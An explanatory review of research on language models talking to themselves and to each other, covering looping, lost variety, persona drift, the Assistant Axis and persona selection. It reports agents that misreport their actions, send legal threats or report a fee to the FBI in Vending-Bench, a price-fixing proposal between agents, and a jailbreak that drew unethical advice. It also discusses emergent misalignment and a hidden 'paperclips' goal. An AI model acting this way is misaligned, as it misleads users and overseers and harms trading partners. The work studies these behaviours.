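The same experimenter ran the test on checkpoints of OLMo. With checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, the conversations quickly got stuck. Copies of an early checkpoint repeated a list of safety principles with an ever longer chain of postscripts. Copies of a later one sent whole paragraphs back and forth word for word in all five conversations. After DPO, the copies wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and the vampire squid, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations had turned into brief, meditative lines about listening and waiting.

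The finished OLMo models had no signature comparable to GPT-5.2's frameworks. They discussed various subjects, and some conversations ended in long farewells about harbours, tides and stars, which repeated the same sentiment in slightly different words. In the fine-tuning loops, the speaker is recognisable as an assistant because it thanks its partner and offers to help, but it shows little other character. These loops are good examples of conversations that have run out of content without revealing a distinctive persona.

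File compression gives a rough measure of how much the conversations repeat themselves. A reader of the test compressed the saved conversations, and the files for most leading models shrank by a factor of 9 to 15. The files from OLMo 3's fine-tuning checkpoints shrank by a factor of 17 to 57, which indicates far more verbatim repetition. After DPO, the factor for the large Think model was about 16. Files of conversations between two different models shrank by a factor of only 3 to 4, but they may have contained fewer conversations, which would lower the factor.

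The experimenter theorized that a long self-conversation takes a model far from anything in its post-training data, so it falls back on the behaviour of its base model, including repetition. Self-conversation is unusual for a model whose training dialogues had a person on the other side. Base models also loop readily, and the earliest OLMo checkpoints repeated shorter pieces of text than the later ones, as the theory predicts.

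The theory does not easily explain endings with a distinctive style. A base model is not especially prone to writing numbered versions of a governance framework. In OLMo, the meditative lines became more common during reinforcement learning, as the model moved further from its base. A return to the base model should look much the same at every stage. Ko and Geiping describe nearly the opposite view, that a model without a human partner converges on whatever mode its training reinforced most.

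The two explanations may apply to different parts of a conversation. The preoccupations could come from post-training, while the exact phrases repeated at the end could come from the same mechanism that makes base models loop. A direct test would be to run the base model in the same set-up with the same formatting. If its conversations also ended in meditative lines, the case for the fallback theory would be considerably stronger. If they only looped on whatever the opening had mentioned, post-training would be the better explanation for the style.

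### Debates on twenty topics

In free conversations the subject is open, so it is hard to separate a model's manner from its favourite topic. Ko and Geiping instead assigned two copies of a model one of 20 controversial social and policy questions to debate for 20 turns. One copy argued in favour and the other against, and both received prepared arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 debated for only 10 turns because of its cost.

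The researchers turned each reply into an embedding e with 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average embedding of all the replies on the same topic:

x = e − average of e over the topic

Suppose every reply in a debate about drug policy has a high value in some direction because it mentions drugs. The average of replies on that subject has a high value there too, so subtracting it removes the shared part and leaves only how each reply differs from the others. A model that steers every debate towards costs, or towards the debate itself, would still stand out.

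The conversations started in a shared region of this space and moved apart over the 20 turns. Ko and Geiping's separation scores for the final replies, which ranged from 1.5 to 4.1, come from dividing two averages:

S = squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / squared distance to the model's own centre

Nemotron had the lowest score and Gemini Flash the highest. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's. However, a score below 1 is mathematically impossible. The average squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of both sets' spreads and the squared distance between their centres. If W is the spread of each model's endpoints and D the distance between the centres, then

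S = 1 + (W of the neighbour + D²) / W of the model

Two models with the same centre and spread would therefore score 2, even though their regions coincide. Four of the eight scores are below 2. Gemini Flash's high score probably reflects a real separation, but the low scores are compatible with substantial overlap.

Ko and Geiping's control experiments are better evidence for characteristic endpoints. Conversations returned to similar regions with new random seeds, and the pattern persisted with neutral roles and a different embedding model.

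The researchers also had a judge model score every turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery, agreement and intensity. Grok 4.1 was combative, with the most rebuttals and an agreement score of only 0.12. Nemotron scored 0.84 for both intensity and agreement, so its copies agreed emphatically even though they were assigned to opposite sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 against 0.12 for the next model the paper names.

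Anthropic had found the same habit in Haiku 4.5, with half of its free conversations mainly about the conversation itself. The two experiments used different instructions, subjects and judges, which makes this one of the best-supported traits of any model in a self-conversation. A model can comment on a conversation at any point in it, so the habit is neither a topic supplied by the prompt nor a loop.

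### Who pulls whom

If each copy reinforces the other's habits, a partner with different habits should change the result. Ko and Geiping tested this by letting different models debate. On each topic, they drew a line from a model's usual endpoint to its partner's and measured how far along that line the model moved. A value of 0 means the model stayed level with its own endpoint, and 1 means it drew level with its partner's.

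Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, by 0.27 on average, and every partner moved towards it more than it moved towards them, though the difference with Qwen 3.5 was tiny. Gemini Flash moved by 0.54 and Nemotron by 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, by 0.67, but in the published list of pairs it debated only one other model, its close relative GPT-4o mini. The models also moved sideways, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the line's length, so a mixed conversation is not just a blend of two self-conversations.

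The final replies of two debating models were on average 24 percent closer together than the endpoints of their separate self-conversations. Some of this convergence is expected, because two speakers in the same debate respond to the same arguments, whereas the endpoints used for comparison come from different debates. Random variation also inflates the measured influence of the partner. If a model's self-conversation ends in an unusual place, a return to its normal behaviour can count as movement towards the partner, so a model that varies a lot from run to run will seem easier to influence.

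The trait scores are less vulnerable to these problems. Models commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku 4.5 than when they debated their own copies. They also flattered more when their partner was Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. In the February test, Grok had a similar influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which soon adopted much of Grok's grandiose style. The two invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote vows to honour it. Sonnet then said they seemed to be stuck in a pattern, but they still ended by exchanging small squares and waves.

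Opinions behaved differently from manner. Ko and Geiping had the models rate their own position on a scale from 1 to 5 after each turn. When the models had neutral roles and talked to a copy of themselves, each settled at its own level. Grok leaned towards support and Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint, but neither moved steadily towards an extreme. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their assigned positions, while Grok kept to a strongly supportive one. In the simple model of amplification, the factor g seems to be below 1 for opinions in these debates. If Claude Opus 4's bliss did grow through mutual reinforcement, warmth must compound more readily than a view on public policy.

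## Do agents left without new input lose their variety?

Conversations of 20 or 30 turns are too short to show whether a model has settled permanently. Kong and colleagues ran conversations of 1,000 rounds, with three agents instead of two. The agents kept introducing new words to the end, but the meaning of what they wrote changed very little after the early rounds. How much variety they lost is less clear, because their conversations were already narrow at the start.

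### A thousand rounds with nothing to do

The prompt gave each agent a name and placed it in an infinite space without rules, where it could take any action, alone or with the others. The agents had no task, reward or outside input. In every round they wrote in random order, and a separate model chose who received each message. Each agent saw the recent conversation and some older exchanges retrieved from its memory.

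The main trials used five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model had three runs, and all three agents in a run were copies of that model. The researchers divided each run into 100 blocks of ten rounds and tracked four measures across them.

| Curve | What it measures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | different words used since the start | kept growing |
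| Within-run diversity | distance from the first stretch | rose early, then levelled off |
| Divergence degree | distance from the previous stretch | settled after the early rounds |
| Cross-run diversity | distance between runs of one model | stayed limited |

On average, the last 500 rounds were at a cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten. Over the second half of the runs, the distance from the start grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

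The vocabulary would keep growing even if words were drawn at random from a fixed list, each with its usual frequency, because rare words take a long time to come up. Such a process would have produced 3,382 different words after 500 rounds, and the agents produced 3,572. In the last 200 rounds, however, the agents introduced new words at twice the random rate, 0.70 per 100 words compared with 0.35.

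### How narrow is 0.192?

To check that the distances reflect meaning, Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 compare 200 pairs of stretches without seeing the embeddings. The further apart two stretches were, the less similar the judges found them, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. But these correlations don't show whether 0.192 is a small distance for two stretches of a long conversation.

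Long stretches tend to look alike because their differences average out. Each stretch contained about 70 messages. Suppose every message's embedding is the sum of a part common to the whole conversation and an independent part of its own, and that two single messages have a cosine similarity of c on average. Then the averages of two sets of n messages have a similarity of about

nc / (nc + 1 − c)

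If c is 0.4, two single messages are 0.6 apart, the averages of ten messages are 0.13 apart, and the averages of 70 are 0.02 apart. So three speakers who drew on the same wide range of subjects for 1,000 rounds would score about 0.02, well below what the models scored. The calculation is rough because the software embedded long passages whole instead of averaging separate messages. But it means that stretches can be a small distance apart and still contain plenty of variety, and that 0.192 probably reflects some real movement.

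Measures of the variety within a stretch avoid this problem, but they give different estimates of how much was lost. When the researchers sampled ten snippets of 16 tokens at a time, the effective number of different snippets (the Vendi Score) fell only from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last. The drop was larger when they used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. The effective number of topics per stretch fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

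### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues found less variety in discussions among language models than in human discussions of the same questions. They took six questions from the forum AskReddit, had three-agent groups from four model families discuss them, and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of the Reddit comments. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models. Among twenty passages of 100 tokens each, the effective number of different passages was about 11 for people and 5 for models.

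Most of that gap was there from the beginning. Between the early and late parts of the discussion, the models lost only about 0.3 of their five effective passages. A larger comparison, with 2,000 Reddit threads and the original topic-free conversations, points the same way. The second message was already 0.69 away from the first on Reddit and 0.28 away in the models' conversations. By message 92, the distances were 0.75 and 0.46, so the models had closed part of the gap. (The Reddit threads had less room to move, as they started near the distance between unrelated subjects.)

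The comparison with Reddit also favors people, because a popular thread collects separate replies from many contributors, while each group of agents consisted of three copies of one model. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference in distance only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.13, but no thread had as few speakers as the models' conversations, so the adjustment relies on extrapolation. A fairer comparison would be three friends talking for a weekend without new input, though such groups would be harder to recruit.

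### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

The researchers tried thirteen kinds of change to the set-up, mostly in runs of 200 rounds with three runs per condition. The table lists an effect only if it remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Change | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 2 | lower in 1 of 4 models | lower in 2 of 4 models |
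| Longer messages | no clear change | lower in 3 of 4 models |
| Decoding that avoids recent content | no clear change | lower |
| No long-term memory | no clear change | lower |
| More varied memories | no clear change | lower in 2 of 4 models |
| Different prompts and personas | lower in 3 of 22 comparisons | lower in 11 of 22 |
| Three different models together | no clear change | lower |
| Models with fewer refusals | no clear change | lower in 1 of 2 models |
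| Reducing flattery | no clear change | no clear change |
| Training for diversity | higher at first only | higher |
| One, five or ten agents | no clear change | lower in 5 of 11 comparisons |
| Other agent software | no clear change | lower in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | no clear change | no clear change |

Some of the differences reported as "no clear change" are large, but three runs are too few to measure them precisely. With the AutoGen software, Phi-4's distance from the start more than doubled, from about 0.17 to 0.37, yet did not meet the threshold for a clear change. A direct instruction to avoid repetition raised the same measure in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09. The study provides good evidence that none of these remedies is dependable, but weaker evidence that none of them works.

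Raising the temperature had the most striking effect. As it rose from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini showed the same pattern. At temperature 2, the text was largely incoherent. By the second round, Phi-4 was mixing "Pentagon", "Coffee" and "Tiffany" with scraps of computer code. One jumble of unrelated words has much the same embedding as another, because neither has a subject. The small distances at this temperature therefore reflect a loss of coherence rather than agents settling on one idea.

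Every 30 rounds, the researchers added unrelated passages to the prompts of three GPT-4-mini agents to push their conversation in new directions. The conversation moved away briefly and then returned to its narrow range. This resembles the test of giving a stalled conversation a new topic, and the return suggests that a lack of new material wasn't the only cause of the repetition. But the passages never entered the agents' memory, and an agent that could keep what it had read and look up more might behave differently.

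The diversity training rewarded Qwen-7B for text unlike the recent rounds, the opening rounds and the other agents' messages. The model's distance from the start rose by 0.40, but most of that came from one early jump. Measured from the second stretch instead of the first, the rise was 0.09 and not significant. Each run ended up repeating its own nonsense. One kept repeating "next" and the Chinese for "next step", while another repeated "mathematical". At temperature 2, by contrast, every run drew on the whole vocabulary and the nonsense looked alike across runs.

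Some of the other results have simpler explanations than collapse. In one condition, the three agents received biographies of the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo. The distance between runs fell, as expected when every run uses the same three biographies. But the three experts moved no farther from the start than three unnamed assistants did.

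Two of the interventions tested whether flattery or safety training causes the narrowing. Adjusting Llama 3 8B's internal activity cut its tendency to agree with the user's stance by 58 percent but did not make the conversations more varied. The adjusted model also struggled to agree that 2 + 2 = 4. Models that hobbyists had tuned to refuse less still stayed within a narrow range. Flattery and safety training are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Kong and colleagues suggest that the narrowing may come from the way language models generate text, since each new message depends on the ones before it. Their experiments can't rule out post-training in general as the cause, because they did not compare any base model with its post-trained version.

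### Copying from the conversation

The evidence for this explanation comes from attention heads in Llama 3 8B. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it read conversation transcripts. They located its induction heads, which copy earlier patterns, then looked for places in the transcripts where a token had usually preceded one continuation but sometimes others.

At 759 such places, the usual continuation scored on average 3.9 logits higher than the alternatives, a difference that makes one token about 50 times as probable as another. It was also the model's top prediction 61 percent of the time. The four strongest induction heads put 21 percent of their attention on earlier places where this continuation had occurred, compared with 13 percent on comparable places with a different continuation. The prediction was stronger where the heads put more attention on the earlier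 occurrences, and the extra attention to those occurrences grew slightly over the conversation.

This fits the idea that models increasingly copy from earlier in the conversation, but it is a correlation. Any competent predictor would favour a continuation that had been common so far. Doan and colleagues disabled the heads in their study of repetition, but Kong and colleagues did not test whether doing so would make the conversation more varied.

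Rare words also tended to disappear. Of the most frequent tenth of words in the early text, 92 percent were still in use after 200 rounds, compared with 17 percent of the rarest tenth. Some of this would happen in any text, because a word used only once may never come up again.

### A persona or a shortage of content?

A narrow range of meaning might come from a single persona, a lack of new content, or both. The classifier that identifies models supports the idea that each model has a lasting manner. It was trained on separate 200-round runs of the five models, then tested on the long runs. Its accuracy was 93 percent over the first 200 rounds and 99 percent over the last 200, so the models became, if anything, easier to tell apart as the conversations narrowed.

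When the researchers grouped stretches of Phi-4's conversations by embedding, they found two clusters, both of which appeared in all three runs. The most distinctive words in one cluster included "information", "clarity" and "context", and those in the other included "feedback", "engagement" and "implement". Although Phi-4 was placed in an infinite space without rules, its conversations resembled a project meeting. Its manner sounds like the Assistant's, even with no user to help, but a list of words can't establish the speaker's values.

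The models did not all end up with the same character. In a separate comparison, all four models moved from making statements towards asking questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached while the other three became warmer. Runs of the same model could also stay in different regions, although these regions were close together. A model can evidently keep its recognisable manner while its content varies somewhat between runs.

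Compression tests give separate evidence that each run reused its own material. The later stretches of a run became easier to compress when the program had access to that run's earlier text. Earlier text from another run of the same model helped less, and this gap widened slightly over time. If the model's general style were the only cause, another run's text should have helped about as much. The best explanation is therefore that the model kept a stable style while producing less and less new content, and that the averaging made the conversations look less varied than they were.

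The same kind of curve appeared without a conversation partner. A single agent that read only its own earlier messages moved away from its start and then levelled off.

### Agents with an identity

In early 2026, Tim Kellogg and Strix, an AI agent that Kellogg had built on Claude, ran small, informal trials to test whether a richer identity would keep an agent's output varied. They let a model talk to itself and looked for collapsed stretches, which Strix's *Collapse Dynamics* (2026) defines as three or more messages in a row with a similarity above 0.9. This rule catches word-for-word loops but would miss a model that alternated between two messages, as in the paraphrase cycles.

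In *The Boredom Experiments*, Strix reports that GPT-4o-mini began by exploring philosophy, fiction and mathematics. From about the twelfth message it mostly listed things it could explore, and by the twentieth it was repeating the same sentence structures. Strix reports that 34 percent of the conversation was collapsed with notes describing a persona and its values, compared with 47 percent without them. Strix also gives 0.47 as the average similarity between successive messages in the first trial, so he or she may have confused the two measures.

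Another comparison was between 651 lines of notes that a real agent called Void had built up over months and a four-line persona that the experimenters had invented. The collapse rates were the same, but Void's notes led to musings on consciousness and existence, while the invented persona led to more practical ones. Strix concluded from this that an identity affects where an agent ends up more than whether it collapses. That would make the persona and running out of content largely independent, as in the imaginary models A and B, but the evidence comes from reading a few transcripts.

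The choice of model seemed to matter more than the notes.

| Model | Runs | Share of conversation collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 3 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 3 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | 3 | 0 to 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 61% |

Llama kept writing the same piece of code, and Qwen without reasoning kept offering further help. Of these two loops, only Qwen's suggests a persona, that of the Assistant.

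Results on this scale can easily reverse. Strix once thought that models which activate only some of their parameters for each token resisted collapse, because one such model had stayed varied while an ordinary one had looped. But when Kellogg and Strix compared two closely matched Qwen models, the ordinary one resisted collapse better. The difference that reasoning made to Qwen3-8B was larger and more consistent, but that result also comes from only six runs.

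### A vending machine and the FBI

A working agent has a goal and receives new information, so it should be less likely to run out of things to do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set the prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. These models are now obsolete, but the transcripts are still some of the most detailed examples of long-running agents going wrong.

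On average, every model stopped making sales before its runs ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold for 102 days, GPT-4o for 65 and Claude 3.5 Haiku for 8. Many of the failures began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early, and received an error. The agent treated this as a crisis, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

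In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then noticed that the account was still being charged the $2 fee and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The software kept responding with the same request to continue the mission. Sonnet replied with legal notices, then a declaration that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence, then a stage direction for complete silence, and finally an empty message.

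Claude Opus 4's free conversations also ended in stage directions and blank messages, but after talk of cosmic unity, whereas Sonnet's followed a dispute about a vending machine. The Sonnet result comes from one run of an older model, but it suggests that a model that has to keep replying when it has nothing to add can fall into near-silence, whatever the subject was.

The run also shows that an agent with access to the outside world can cut itself off from it. The agent's own actions moved time forward in the simulation. Once Sonnet stopped ordering, stocking and checking, it received little except the same reminder. Removing the daily fee had a similar but milder effect on GPT-4o mini, which sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

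A full memory doesn't explain the failures. Sonnet kept making sales for 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the correlation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.17. Gemini 2.0 Flash also recovered after hundreds of despairing messages. It began narrating its own story in the third person, and in doing so used the date on an old email to work out that its stock had arrived. It then made some sales.

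The models failed in different styles. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages politely saying it would advance to the next day without using the tool to do so. Both Claude models turned to the law, which might reflect a shared character, but two runs are too few to tell.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls such episodes meltdowns and looks for them automatically by calculating the entropy of an agent's tool calls within a moving window. An agent that only waits for the next day has an entropy of zero. Low entropy is not a fault in itself, though, because variety matters less in running a shop than in brainstorming. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the same routine every day, checking its balance, recording the results and reordering when stock ran low, and earned more than the human tester.

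Newer models can run such a business for much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a year and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The final balances don't show whether any agent became repetitive.

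An agent can also do its job during the day and drift into unrelated conversation at night. Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a real shop, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive to put it under more pressure to perform. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the two spent their nights discussing eternal transcendence. The theme resembles the endings of Claude Opus 4's free conversations, although these agents had business roles. This is some evidence that the tendency returns when the work stops, but it is an anecdote about one pair of agents.

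### Taking on the partner's role

Agents can also lose their assigned character while they still have plenty to discuss. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent play a customer and another a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each had its own goals and private information. Sometimes the customer began to speak as though it worked for the hotel. The researchers call this echoing, and used GPT-4o to check more than 2,500 conversations for it. The model's judgements agreed with people's 91 percent of the time.

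The rate of echoing ranged from 5 to 70 percent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations in every setting, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 percent. GPT-4o did so in 58 percent of car sales but only 17 percent of supply negotiations. Reasoning models averaged 33 percent, only slightly below the 38 percent for other models. These figures cover only the 93 percent of conversations that ended in a deal, so they leave out any role confusion that prevented one.

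Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations of only about nine or ten turns. It therefore tended to appear near the end, when the customer and seller are both confirming the same booking and may sound alike anyway. Having each agent state its role in every message reduced the echoing rate to 9 percent in the GPT and Claude models tested, so the agents could evidently still play the customer when reminded to.

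Customers took on the seller's role far more often than sellers took on the customer's, so the behaviour may not be the imitation its name suggests. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training emphasises the business side of such exchanges. A polite seller who answers questions and proposes options is close to the Assistant, so the customer may be returning to the model's default persona rather than copying its partner. Pairing the customer with a rude, unhelpful seller would help to separate the two explanations. A customer that also became rude would be imitating the seller, while one that began offering help would more likely be returning to the default persona.

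### Moltbook

The largest collection of text by agents comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post and comment in communities called submolts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), an early study of the network, found that after the first burst of activity, the average embedding of a day's posts was almost identical to the next day's. The embeddings of individual posts remained far apart, so the study concluded that the network was not becoming steadily more uniform.

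Arithmetic nearly guarantees the stable average. If individual posts have a similarity of only 0.1 and there are 1,000 a day, the averages for consecutive days will have a similarity of 0.99. The real evidence is the distances between individual posts, which show that a network of agents can keep its variety for at least a few weeks.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a later study of how that variety is organised, covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to the end of July. Moltbook's communities were more alike than Reddit's, and the link between a community and the content of its posts weakened over time. The agents also tended to post comments without replying to each other. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because posts can remain varied overall while every community comes to contain the same mixture.

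Moltbook is a poor test of a closed loop, however. Both studies cover only what the accounts publish, so they can't show what instructions an agent has, which model it runs on or what it has read elsewhere. A varied network could also consist of thousands of agents that each repeat themselves, just as the diversity training made Qwen's runs differ while each one looped. To check this, researchers would have to follow individual accounts over time and measure how much each one still changes.

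## Is one stable persona a fault or a goal?

Most studies of narrowing treat lost variety as damage, but developers of assistants have reasons to want some narrowing, because a person who asks the same question twice usually hopes for the same answer. Readers were already arguing about this in the comments on Janus's 2022 post, and the debate has since shifted from whether a model should give consistent answers to whether it should have a consistent character.

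### Why a developer might want one character

One commenter told janus that OpenAI meant text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, "not to sample from possible worlds". Suppose someone asks whether a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 80 percent. A model that imitates a range of writers would say "yes" in 80 percent of conversations and "no" in the rest, whereas the intended assistant would say "probably" every time.

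If the 80 percent is accurate, a model that samples its answers would be right 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80 percent for a model that always gave the likelier one. Two people who asked the sampling model the same question would get opposite answers 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

A single character is also easier to test. If a second, more careless persona appears in one conversation out of a thousand, a test of 200 conversations has an 82 percent chance of missing it. But a predictable character can still make the same mistake repeatedly. The advice models that Kumar and colleagues studied consistently reassured people who needed to be challenged.

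### Who needs more than one

The same commenter agreed that narrow output is sometimes undesirable and thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model. They said one technical obstacle is that a reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect that everyone who asks for a random number gets the same one.

Other commenters suggested two remedies but reported no experiments on either. One was to show human raters three samples from each model at once, so that sameness would count against the model. The other was to put the rater's ID number in front of each training example. The model would learn that rater 56 and rater 78 have different opinions, and a user could then ask how rater 101, who doesn't exist, would answer. Since the model could not have memorised that rater's views, it would have to draw from the whole range of opinions.

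The most obvious complaint comes from writers, who can find a model's default style hard to change. In 2023, Sawicki and colleagues gave GPT models 17 poems as examples and asked for more in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for not rhyming. Only about a quarter of the results departed from regular, rhymed verse. Those models are obsolete, and rhyme is a habit of style rather than a whole character, but the default persisted in most of the results despite 17 counterexamples. People who simulate surveys need respondents who disagree, and role-playing models often don't provide them. A group of agents built on one persona may also have trouble correcting its own blind spots.

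### Persona drift

Persona drift is the opposite failure, in which a model gradually stops behaving as the character it started as. Early work studied characters that developers assign in the system prompt, the instructions at the top of a conversation. Ko and Geiping cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Li and colleagues attributed it to "attention decay", in which the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. For example, a 100-token prompt makes up a quarter of the text after one 300-token round and 4 percent after eight such rounds.

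Lu and colleagues ran long conversations without a system prompt, and the models still drifted away from their default persona. Decaying attention to a system prompt therefore can't explain this drift.

### Finding the Assistant inside a model

To measure this drift, Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. For each of 275 roles, they combined five system prompts with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They included a question about how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, because a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer it differently. They used a judge model to remove answers that did not express the role, then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector for that role.

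The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. Along the first direction, the ordinary Assistant was only 3 percent of the range from one end. Along the next nine, it was much nearer the middle.

They defined the Assistant Axis itself by a simpler subtraction:

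v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation over fully played roles

Projecting a reply onto v gives a single number that indicates how Assistant-like the model's activity is. The subtraction gave much the same direction as the first component, and Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction for other models, where the first component might represent something else.

A direction can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also added multiples of v to the models' activations during text generation. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When they shifted its activations away from the Assistant, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo.

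Part of the axis seems to predate post-training. The researchers took it from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama and applied it to the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose.

### Which conversations move a model

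Three frontier models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three models being tested stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Individual messages also differed in their effect. A request for a checklist kept the model close to the persona, while a demand to describe what the air tastes like when the tokens run out moved it away.

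The model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Drift in a conversation may therefore come largely from changes in the user's messages rather than from a slow slide in the model itself.

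In one conversation, ordinary questions brought Qwen back toward the Assistant persona. The user began with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. Qwen played along and gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activity returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

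Distance from the Assistant only moderately predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models play a role for one turn, then asked a harmful question. The correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

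### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then tested whether keeping a model near the Assistant would make it safer. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis. If h is the activation and v has length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 7 stays as it is, because min(2, 0) is zero. An activation with a projection of 3 gains 2v, which raises its projection to 5. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays the same.

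The researchers got the best results by setting the minimum, τ, at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, close to the Assistant's own average. A minimum that high probably alters many ordinary replies as well as extreme ones. The researchers applied the minimum to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona willing to answer it. Without capping, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. A cut of that size would still leave harmful answers about 26 to 35 percent of the time. The models' scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few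 improved slightly.

The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so new prompts might show a smaller benefit. They did replay several separate conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and mentioned worried relatives. Without the cap, Qwen called the user a pioneer, but with it Qwen responded more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and no real users took part.

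The ability tests did not include fiction, role-play or repeated sampling, and this gap matters more for the dispute about variety. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as rougher and more ironic prose, were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. A cap that steadies a model with a distressed user might therefore also make a novelist's narrator sound like the Assistant. One hopeful sign is that the capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker in the insider-trading conversation, but refused the requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

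### Training as a choice among characters

Marks and colleagues, one of whom, Jack Lindsey, also worked on the Assistant Axis, offer a theory of why there is a default character to drift from. Their persona selection model holds that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about who is speaking:

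P(persona | answer, prompt) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | prompt, persona)

This helps explain emergent misalignment. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99 percent probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer and 1 percent to it being a saboteur. The programmer would write insecure code for an ordinary request 1 percent of the time, and the saboteur would do so 90 percent of the time. After one example of insecure code, the saboteur's probability rises from 1 to about 48 percent, and a saboteur is likely to behave badly in other situations too. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the example doesn't change the probabilities. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the broad misalignment.

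The theory also fits some odd behaviour that developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar, as a human writer would. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

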